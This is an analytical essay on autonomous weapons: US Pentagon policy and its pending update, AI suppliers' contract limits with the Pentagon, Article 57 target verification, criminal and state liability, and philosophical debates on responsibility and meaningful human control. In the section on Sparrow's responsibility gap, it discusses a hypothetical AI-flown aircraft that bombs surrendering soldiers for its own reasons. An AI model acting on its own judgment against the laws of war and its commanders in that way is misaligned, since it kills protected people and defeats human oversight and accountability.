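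This defence works best when the people who exercise judgment early can predict what the weapon will encounter. They often can at sea, but they know much less about what a drone will encounter during several hours over a town. Even a good design review can't establish whether a school bus will be on the road that afternoon. Reviewers may demand a smaller search area or a working data link, but the directive doesn't require them to. It also defines reducing failures as bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and gives no figure for what is acceptable. Figures may exist elsewhere, since the under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

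Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It knew of no weapon that had gone through the directive's review, and a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems, so outsiders could not monitor whether the department followed its own policy. If an American drone destroyed a farmer's lorry, the Pentagon could say that senior officials had reviewed the design, that the operator was trained and that the commander had exercised appropriate judgment. A journalist could not check these claims without the review file, the test results and the commander's orders.

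The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and send them a report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's criticism therefore holds for the public but somewhat less for legislators, who can ask for the files even if they rarely publish what they learn.

Internal oversight needs staff as well as rules. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's strategy for responsible AI. But by February 2026, the office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Congress's auditors, cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

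### The directive in December 2026

The January 2023 text still appears to be in force, although an update is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June to speed up the adoption of AI in national security, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. No update had appeared publicly by early December, though the memorandum also provided for a classified annex, and the Pentagon's notices to Congress about changes may not become public.

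The memorandum gives little indication of how the rules on selecting targets should change. It calls for the update to "respect the chain of command" and to fit a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Applied strictly to drones in flight, this definition would rule out any that nobody can watch or recall. But the Pentagon could equally read it to mean correcting a drone's software after a mission.

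While the update was pending, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) argued that people still had no agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" and were conflating different categories, and called for tighter definitions within the existing framework. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made much the same point before the 2023 revision, noting that the Pentagon used terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining them. Tighter wording would help with the overlap between "can" and "intended", but less with the lorries at the crossroads, where the facts are uncertain and the words are clear enough.

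In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put more of the policy into law. The bill would write the existing review into statute and require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, fail-safes for manual control and records of target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress enacted those requirements and the courts and the Pentagon took them literally, a drone with no data link, like those reportedly launched near Chasiv Yar, would be hard to approve. The 2023 directive allows such a drone if it passes the review. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it is not an attempt to stop autonomous weapons. It would add work for the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

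Meanwhile the Pentagon is reorganising to field more drones. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to create a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, as Williams reported in *Under new management* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters led by a four-star officer that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes.

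The command does not yet exist, and establishing it as a unified combatant command requires legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo with plans to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

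Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Many of these could be remotely piloted, with humans selecting every target. Tan describes this kind of confusion. The directive already covers combatant commands, so the new command would not be allowed to use unapproved autonomous weapons. But it assigns design and testing to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command gains its own power to develop and buy weapons, the directive would need to be updated to make clear that the command has those duties too.

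### A limit in the supplier's contract

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to prevent the Pentagon from making one of these choices. It had supplied its model Claude to the department under a contract that prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which relates the court's account of the dispute. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language.

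In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets (Amodei, 2026). He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them and that proper safeguards did not exist.

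Before Amodei published his refusal, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. Anthropic later said that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Both sides had a point, because a ban on one use leaves every attack to commanders but stops senior officials from deciding whether a particular weapon may select its own targets, a choice the directive gives them.

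Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction later that month, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found ample support for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The ruling concerned procurement and did not settle whether such models can select targets reliably. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

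OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows all lawful uses but bars the department from using its models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents this restriction as part of a firm red line. The restriction is weaker than it looks because the directive requires human judgment, not human control of each attack. Using the models to direct an autonomous weapon that had passed the senior review might therefore not breach the contract.

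OpenAI also maintains that the contract refers to today's policies, and that its models must stay within them even if the Pentagon changes the rules. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) addressed that question in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, two days after OpenAI published the terms. The published terms give the date of the 2023 directive only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" with no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

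OpenAI's technical limit may matter more. It provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices such as drones. A cloud model cannot select a target for a drone if an enemy has jammed the drone's link, and jamming is one of the main reasons to let a drone choose its own targets. The model could still send a target to a drone with a working link, unless OpenAI's filters or staff stopped it.

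Trump's June memorandum may also put pressure on that arrangement. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military missions depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. OpenAI has kept full discretion over the safety software that runs with its models. The memorandum does not specify whether a filter that refuses a request counts as preventing use.

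Even a strict contract restricts only the supplier's own models. A military can train its own, much smaller vision program to recognise lorries and run it on a drone with a computer like the one in the Molniya.

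## Whether a target can be verified before it has been found

An attack must comply with the law of armed conflict, whatever a directive or a supplier's contract allows. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take precautions, including verifying their targets. An officer can check a particular lorry before firing at it, but when an officer launches an autonomous weapon, the weapon has not yet selected a target. Lawyers disagree about how the officer can comply in that case.

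### What Article 57 requires

Under the article, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must take every feasible step to confirm that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it as low as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

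These steps serve two judgements, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on a rocket launcher beside an occupied school can satisfy distinction and still be disproportionate.

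"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones such as the danger to soldiers sent to gather more information. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that the protocol's negotiators rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified a military target, which Britain, for one, thought unrealistic. The duty is therefore to try to verify the target, and an attacker can kill a civilian by mistake without breaking it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Sari treats the verification duty as customary law, which binds states that never signed.

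States also differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". In the earlier invented example, where 47 percent of flagged objects were real targets, an officer who knew nothing else about a flagged object would not meet Norway's standard. Searching a better-chosen area raised the share to 82 percent, which would meet Norway's standard but perhaps not France's.

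### Verifying at launch

On one reading, commanders can meet the duty to verify targets when they choose the weapon, the area and the time. This reading follows from an argument that Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, made against Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Schmitt distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons used unlawfully. For example, Iraq could lawfully fire its inaccurate Scud missiles at troops in open desert, but not at cities.

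In the same way, Schmitt argued, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, provided that its range or programming keeps it there. Using the same weapon along a road with mixed traffic could be unlawful. Lawfulness then depends heavily on what humans know before launch about where and when the weapon will operate. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) added that some of these weapons might be usable in ways that harm fewer civilians than other weapons do.

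The ICRC also puts the legal judgement at activation, but its reason is that only humans may make such judgements and the weapon needs no human after that point. The commander has to be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict operating limits. It would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, which would rule out trucks that are lawful targets only while an army uses them.

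The ICRC doubts that any limits would be enough for attacks on people, since a soldier may surrender between launch and strike. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in August, it warned of possible violations of the ban on "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors (ICRC, 2026).

### Sari's argument

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that nobody can finish verifying the target at launch. The argument has six steps:

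1. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which means particular people or objects. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not tell an officer whether the thing a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry.
2. Verification has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on the object, and confirming that this is the object the weapon is about to hit. Sari calls the last part individuation.
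3. The duty continues until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian manuals, for example, do not let attackers rely on an approved target list without checking that the intelligence is still current.
4. When an officer activates an autonomous weapon, nobody has yet picked out a particular object. If somebody had, the weapon would not be selecting its own target.
5. Individuation must therefore happen after activation, and the weapon has to do it.
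6. Either no autonomous weapon can ever comply, or a machine may carry out part of the verification. Sari concludes that a machine may, because neither the ICRC nor most states regard all such weapons as unlawful, and nothing in Article 57 reserves the work to humans.

The first step has good support in case law. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target. They found none, and did not accept a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

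The fourth step is easier to question. If an officer has identified all six vehicles in a desert valley as enemy tanks, and soldiers have closed every way in, then the officer has already verified whichever tank the weapon picks. Sari could answer that the six tanks are a specific group of targets, so under the draft definition in the Geneva talks the weapon is not autonomous on this occasion. That answer works, but it makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition, because a weapon stops counting as autonomous whenever humans verify everything at launch. Schmitt's tank formation in the desert may be such a case. The real disagreement is about launches where the officer does not know exactly what is in the area.

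For those launches, some lawyers accept the conclusion Sari wants to avoid. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because machines cannot exercise the discretion the law requires. Most states disagree. Their disagreement is good evidence of how they understand their obligations, but it does not show where the argument fails.

### What the machine verifies and what humans keep

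Sari applies the argument to two weapons, one modelled on Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets with a camera. In standard use, the operator assigns a particular target to each SPICE-250. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks the targets it finds and divides its attack among them.

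| Part of verification | Harpy | The imagined SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The seeker listens for radar signals | The camera searches for vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | The machine compares the signal with a stored library, to a certainty that humans set | The machine compares the image with features it has learned, to a certainty that humans set |
| Deciding what is lawful to attack | Humans, before launch | Humans, before launch, unless the machine adjusts its own profiles |
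| Individuation | The machine, when a signal matches | The machine, which must also keep track of the vehicle until impact |

Harpy leaves more of the legal judgement to humans than the camera weapon does, because the signal it detects is the feature they used to define the target. The camera weapon relies on visual features, perhaps the outline of a turret, that are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. If it also changes its target profiles or certainty threshold as it learns, it starts to replace the legal judgement that humans made before launch.

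Humans also have to decide whether the machine is good enough. According to Sari, people must verify a target if it is feasible and they can do so more reliably than the weapon. If involving them would remove nearly all the military advantage, a sufficiently accurate machine may carry out all four parts. A human check can also make things worse. Schmitt gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

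Proportionality is harder to fit into this division of labour. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders until a target has been chosen, because the harm depends on where the target is. The weapon could then send its sensor data to a human, do the weighing itself, or break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian property nearby. Sari accepts that current AI cannot do this weighing. The original Harpy in autonomous mode can do none of the three, since it has only a radio seeker and no human to send data to. Its crew can comply only by making sure before launch that few civilians are near any radar it might find. So for a weapon that armies have used for decades, Sari's account still depends on the kind of judgement at launch that Sari considers incomplete.

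### A lorry that arrives ten minutes later

Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition at 2 p.m. into a valley where surveillance has found enemy lorries and no civilians. The weapon will search for 40 minutes. At 2.10, a farmer's lorry enters the valley, and the weapon misidentifies it as military and destroys it, killing the farmer.

On Schmitt's approach, the launch is judged by what the officer could reasonably have expected at 2 p.m. Suppose civilian vehicles use the valley at random times, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of t hours is 1 − e^(−t), or 49 percent for 40 minutes and 15 percent for 10. An officer who knew about this traffic could hardly call the farmer's arrival unforeseeable. If civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike, the ICRC would call the launch an indiscriminate attack. But if the road had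 been closed for weeks and surveillance had shown no movement, the officer probably met the duty.

Under Sari's approach, a sound judgement at 2 p.m. is not enough, because someone or something still had to verify the lorry after it arrived. If the weapon was sending video and an operator was free to watch, the attackers did everything feasible only if the operator looked. If nobody could have looked, a court would ask whether the weapon's matching was reliable enough for a reasonable commander to trust. The commander has to judge that from test results before launch, so much of the evidence would again concern what people knew at 2 p.m.

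The two approaches therefore differ less in practice than in theory. Even if the officer verified enough at launch, Article 57 requires the attackers to cancel the attack once a mistake becomes apparent, but without a video link it may never become apparent. The ICRC responds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse attackers from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone could have carried out the attack, the officer may have had to use it.

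If the farmer had parked beside a real military lorry, the weapon could have identified its target correctly and still killed the farmer. In that case, only the proportionality judgement would have protected the farmer.

### What counts as one attack

The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but it does not settle when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. A weapon that searches for hours and strikes several times might be making one long attack or several short ones.

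The ICRC counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a person or object, and dates all of them from activation. On this view, the attack on the farmer's lorry began ten minutes before the lorry reached the valley, and a Harpy that dives after circling for nine hours has made a nine-hour attack. Several rules on mines similarly apply as soon as soldiers lay them. Dating attacks from activation also stops attackers from arguing that they owed no precautions at launch because no attack had begun. The view at the other extreme treats each firing as an attack of its own. Sari cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's view that this would essentially preclude autonomous weapons.

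How a court counts attacks also affects proportionality. Suppose an air force sends ten loitering munitions against ten radars, and one radar stands beside a clinic where a strike would probably kill 15 patients. That strike alone gains one radar, but together with the other nine it helps to disable an air-defence network, which is worth far more. Britain, France and Germany are among the states that measure the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common aim, such as disabling one air-defence system, but insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Without such limits, an army could send hundreds of drones along a front for a week and weigh every civilian death against the week's total gains.

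### Liability for the farmer's death

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30 of the statute requires prosecutors to prove intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. In the Lubanga case in 2014, the court's appeals judges interpreted that knowledge requirement as virtual certainty.

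The officer chose a category, enemy lorries, and did not mean to kill a farmer. The death was also far from virtually certain. If one civilian vehicle an hour uses the road and the weapon mistakes one in ten for a military lorry, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle during a 40-minute search is about 6 percent, though that may be enough to make the launch reckless. The court in the Ntaganda case of 2019 defined directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack", so the defence could also argue that the officer did not direct this one, because the officer decided on the attack but the weapon selected the lorry.

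If a commander ordered 100 such launches under the same conditions, the weapons would hit six or seven civilian vehicles on average, and the chance that they would hit none is about 0.1 percent. The commander could be virtually certain that civilians would die, without knowing which ones. A defence lawyer would argue that expecting mistakes is different from directing attacks at civilians, and that the separate crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires clearly excessive harm. The outcome might depend on whether the judges treated the launches as one attack or 100.

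Command responsibility does not easily fill this gap. Article 28 of the statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30's, but Article 28 applies only if a person under the commander has committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. If the operator honestly believed that the valley was clear, there may be no crime for which the commander is liable. Article 28 would be more useful against a commander who ignored reports that an operator was deliberately sending drones into villages.

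Other law has lower standards of fault. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians wilfully and cause death or serious injury, and in the 2003 Galić case the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, though not mere negligence. National law can go further. American military law, for example, punishes soldiers who neglect their duties. Judges may also infer intent from the choice of weapon. Milan Martić had ordered inaccurate cluster rockets fired at Zagreb, and in 2007 the tribunal treated this as an attack on civilians. An officer could face the same inference for sending drones into a busy town if those drones attack any vehicle.

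A state can be responsible even when no individual has committed a crime. Under Article 91 of the protocol, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. The claimant has to prove a violation, but not what the officer intended. Article 57 requires proper precautions but does not require them to succeed, so a death that occurs despite them does not breach it.

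| The officer's situation | Crime under the Rome Statute | Liability for recklessness or negligence | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that civilian vehicles passed constantly and that the weapon could not tell them apart | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Knew of one vehicle an hour and launched anyway | Unlikely | Probably recklessness | Yes |
| Never asked about traffic | Very unlikely | Possibly negligence | Yes, if asking was feasible |
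| Knew that the road was closed, but left a working video link unwatched | No | Possibly negligence | Yes on Sari's reading, less clear on Schmitt's |
| Knew that the road was closed, had a well-tested weapon, and nobody could have checked after launch | No | No | Probably not |

Most wrongful deaths would probably fall in the upper rows, where someone made a choice that a court can examine. The drone that hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia most likely did so because its navigation failed, but a court could still examine the decision to send an experimental drone against a petrol station in a city.

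In the last row, a civilian is dead and the law may hold nobody liable. The same can happen after an attack with an ordinary missile, but circumstances have more time to change when a weapon searches for hours. The draft text from the Geneva talks in June 2026 provides that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines", but this does not establish that any human or state was at fault. States could instead agree to pay compensation for such deaths regardless of fault, much as they agreed in 1972 to do for damage that their space objects cause on the ground.

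## Meaningful human control and the moral case against delegation

Compensation would help the farmer's family, but they would still not know who was to blame for the death. Some philosophers think blame matters so much that no army may use a weapon if typically nobody is to blame for its killings. Others object to letting a machine choose whom to kill, however rarely it errs. Many diplomats and campaigners favour "meaningful human control" as a remedy for both problems. The British campaign group Article 36 has promoted the phrase since 2013, but those who have tried to define it disagree about what it requires.

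### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly hold a human responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that autonomous weapons would create such gaps. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft recognised the surrender but attacked for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft does it.

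The programmers have two defences. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. And if the machine learns from experience, it may do things the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with long-range artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for any resulting deaths. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unreliable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions but don't determine them, and the officer would take the blame for a choice he or she did not make.

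The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that an agent can be blamed only if it can be punished, and that punishment has to make it suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if people could pity the robot's suffering and would owe it an apology if they found it innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

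Sparrow compares intelligent weapons most closely to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices that no adult fully controls, but is too young to bear full blame for them. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to remain in a similar position for the foreseeable future.

The argument also depends on the premise that someone must be answerable for deaths in war. Sparrow defends it as the least respect an army owes its enemies, without which "we treat our enemy like vermin". Relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why, and courts cannot deter war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

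Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this point, and compared them to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument therefore doesn't apply to Harpy, or probably to the Molniya drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia. The Russian swarm design with an onboard language model is closer to his example, though such a model probably doesn't have reasons of its own in the sense his argument requires.

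### Blaming the people who took the risk

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) denies that there is a gap in moral responsibility. He holds that politicians and commanders are responsible for the harm if they used a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable, and that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility.

The case of child soldiers gives some support to Miller's view here, although Sparrow uses it for the opposite purpose. In 2012, in its first conviction, the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The court blamed him for putting them in a war, without needing to show that he controlled each shot they fired.

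By the same reasoning, an officer who launches a machine that bombs surrendering soldiers one time in fifty is to blame for taking that risk, and equally to blame if everyone survives. This is fair to the officer, which was Sparrow's concern. But it gives a dead soldier's relatives less than Sparrow thinks they are owed, because they can identify someone who accepted a one in fifty risk of his death but nobody who chose to kill him.

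Miller also replies that people can be jointly responsible. He describes a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb, a drone crew who study the video, a commander who gives the order and an operator who fires. Each is responsible for his or her own part and, together with the others, for the death. An army can also create responsibilities in advance through the jobs it assigns, for instance by naming an officer who must withdraw a target-recognition program after a set number of errors. Miller would consider criminal liability for whole units, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates.

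Such arrangements can still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept that they are responsible, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. As a result, nobody both understands the danger and expects to be held responsible for it. Miller could reply that whoever runs the training is at fault. That seems right in principle, but an investigator would have to prove it against several people who can each blame someone else.

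### Whether the designers have already decided

Another reply to Sparrow is that the machine decides nothing, because people made the decisions when they designed it. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) argues that an autonomous weapon is either a human institution in physical form or a genuine agent, with nothing in between. If it is an institution, its software is morally no different from an office full of clerks following the same procedure, and the people behind it are responsible. If it is a genuine agent, it bears responsibility itself, but it may also have rights, and making it fight could be wrong. Robillard summarises the argument in a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He regards a death that nobody could have foreseen as an accident, like any other equipment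 failure.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, takes a similar view of the machine but reaches the opposite conclusion about using it. Bellaby argues that a weapon's programming constrains it however much it learns, so its human operators remain responsible. But they must then take the blame for actions they cannot control or reasonably predict, which Bellaby thinks is a reason not to build such weapons. An AI with real autonomy would be no better, since it might reflect on its orders and disagree with them.

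The idea that designers have already decided fits Harpy well, because people chose the radar signals it attacks. It fits a trained image classifier less well, because the engineers who pick the training pictures and set a threshold may never have considered a lorry with a green tarpaulin and a missing wheel. A programmer can lose to their own chess program, so they cannot have chosen its moves in advance. But Robillard doesn't need to claim that designers have already decided. People can be responsible for releasing a process without having decided each of its results, as the owner of a dangerous dog is.

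A commenter on Robillard's post argued that even if some human is always responsible in principle, so many people may have contributed so indirectly that nobody can establish in practice who it was. Better records might solve this problem, but they would not help with Sparrow's imagined bomber.

### The dignity argument

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit a civilian and an officer accepted all blame for what they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the Holy See, among others, considers it wrong in itself to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies. The usual reason is that the machine cannot understand what it is doing. Miller writes that it has no consciousness and cannot recognise innocence, compassion or mercy. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) emphasises the relation between attacker and victim, arguing that even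 an enemy is a person and that killing one respectfully, if that is possible, requires another person to have decided on it.

The obvious reply is that artillery shells and mines don't understand anything either. The philosopher Susanne Burri similarly argues that a lion shows no disrespect to the prey it hunts, and neither does a robot that follows its program. But the lion comparison omits the person who uses the weapon. Someone who releases a lion into a crowded arena disrespects the people in it, and the lion's innocence does not excuse that person.

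In 2007 Sparrow had already accepted part of the reply about mines, counting anti-personnel mines among the immoral weapons partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. A shell is different if a gunner fires it at soldiers whom somebody has seen. But if the gunner shells a crossroads at night in case anyone is there, nobody has decided who dies, and the dignity argument should condemn that too. Its supporters can accept this, but their objection then applies to much of ordinary warfare and not specifically to machines.

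The moral case against delegation also depends on what the machine replaces. A guard may see that an intruder is a terrified boy and hold fire. A sentry gun that replaces the guard removes that chance of mercy. A drone that replaces a night-time barrage removes no such chance and may kill fewer people. The reply about shells therefore works for the drone but not for the sentry gun.

The dignity argument is even weaker for weapons that attack radars or incoming missiles, where any deaths are a side effect. A human decision also does not guarantee respect. If the objection is that nobody considered the victim as a person, it applies almost as much to the hurried approvals that officers described in Gaza as to a machine acting alone.

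### Arkin's claim that machines could behave better

Soldiers do not always show mercy, and they also kill out of fear, anger and revenge. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines without these emotions could one day obey the laws of war better than people do. He argued that programmers could build the laws and the rules of engagement into the machines and make them slower to open fire than soldiers. The Israeli officer who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier made much the same case. Arkin did not claim that the technology existed or assume that the effort to build it would succeed. He described the problems as daunting, above all recognising targets better than humans can.

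Removing emotion reduces wrongful attacks only if the machine adds fewer errors than it removes. Suppose soldiers make a wrongful attack in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, 4 times out of fear or anger and 6 times because they misread the situation. The machine eliminates the 4, but it makes fewer wrongful attacks overall only if it misreads fewer than 10 encounters in 1,000. If an army that no longer risks its own soldiers then enters three times as many encounters, the machine must misread fewer than about 3.3 in 1,000 to reduce the number of wrongful attacks.

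Arkin would need evidence of this kind from realistic encounters, including ones with wounded or surrendering soldiers and civilians who carry guns. A robot can hold its fire because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it, but the pilot of a remotely controlled drone can wait for the same reason. It is therefore often fairer to compare the robot with that pilot, who sits in safety with the same camera, than with a frightened infantryman.

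Averages can also hide unfamiliar kinds of mistake. Researchers have tricked image classifiers into labelling a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, errors that few soldiers would make. Every copy of a program has the same faults, so an enemy who finds a fault can exploit it wherever the program is used.

Miller's deeper objection is that a machine cannot follow a moral rule as such, only a stand-in that its sensors can detect. Instead of a rule to spare the innocent, it might follow a rule to fire only at armed, two-legged figures in uniforms of a certain colour with no other two-legged figure nearby. Miller doubts that anyone will find stand-ins that reliably match moral judgements, and may well be right about proportionality. But Arkin's argument requires only that machines using stand-ins do better than soldiers in some defined setting, and a radar signal is already a good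 stand-in for an air-defence battery.

A machine without anger would also apply a permissive rule just as it would a strict one. Removing emotion does not save the civilians whose deaths the rule accepts, and replacing the soldier removes a person who might have refused the order.

### What control would have to include

Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats that she wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, does not really have control. From these, Roff and Moyes derive four elements:

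1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting.
3. A human acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
4. Humans are accountable to a certain standard.

The list is sensible but imprecise. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human". A drone that breaks off its own attack when it detects a crowd might therefore satisfy the third element even if no human is monitoring it.

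Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more exact theory. They adapt it from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. For weapons, this becomes two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
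- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what its effects may be, and also that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

A program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies illustrates a failure of tracking. Most of the wolf pictures it learned from had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect the snow. Its answers were right for those pictures, but it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a program that learned to recognise army lorries from pictures of muddy roads might attack any lorry on a muddy road. Tracking therefore requires a system to respond correctly in situations that could have happened as well as in those that did.

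Tracing works as it does for a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having drunk beforehand. Neither condition requires a human to approve each attack, and meeting both does not make an attack right. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty of the attack.

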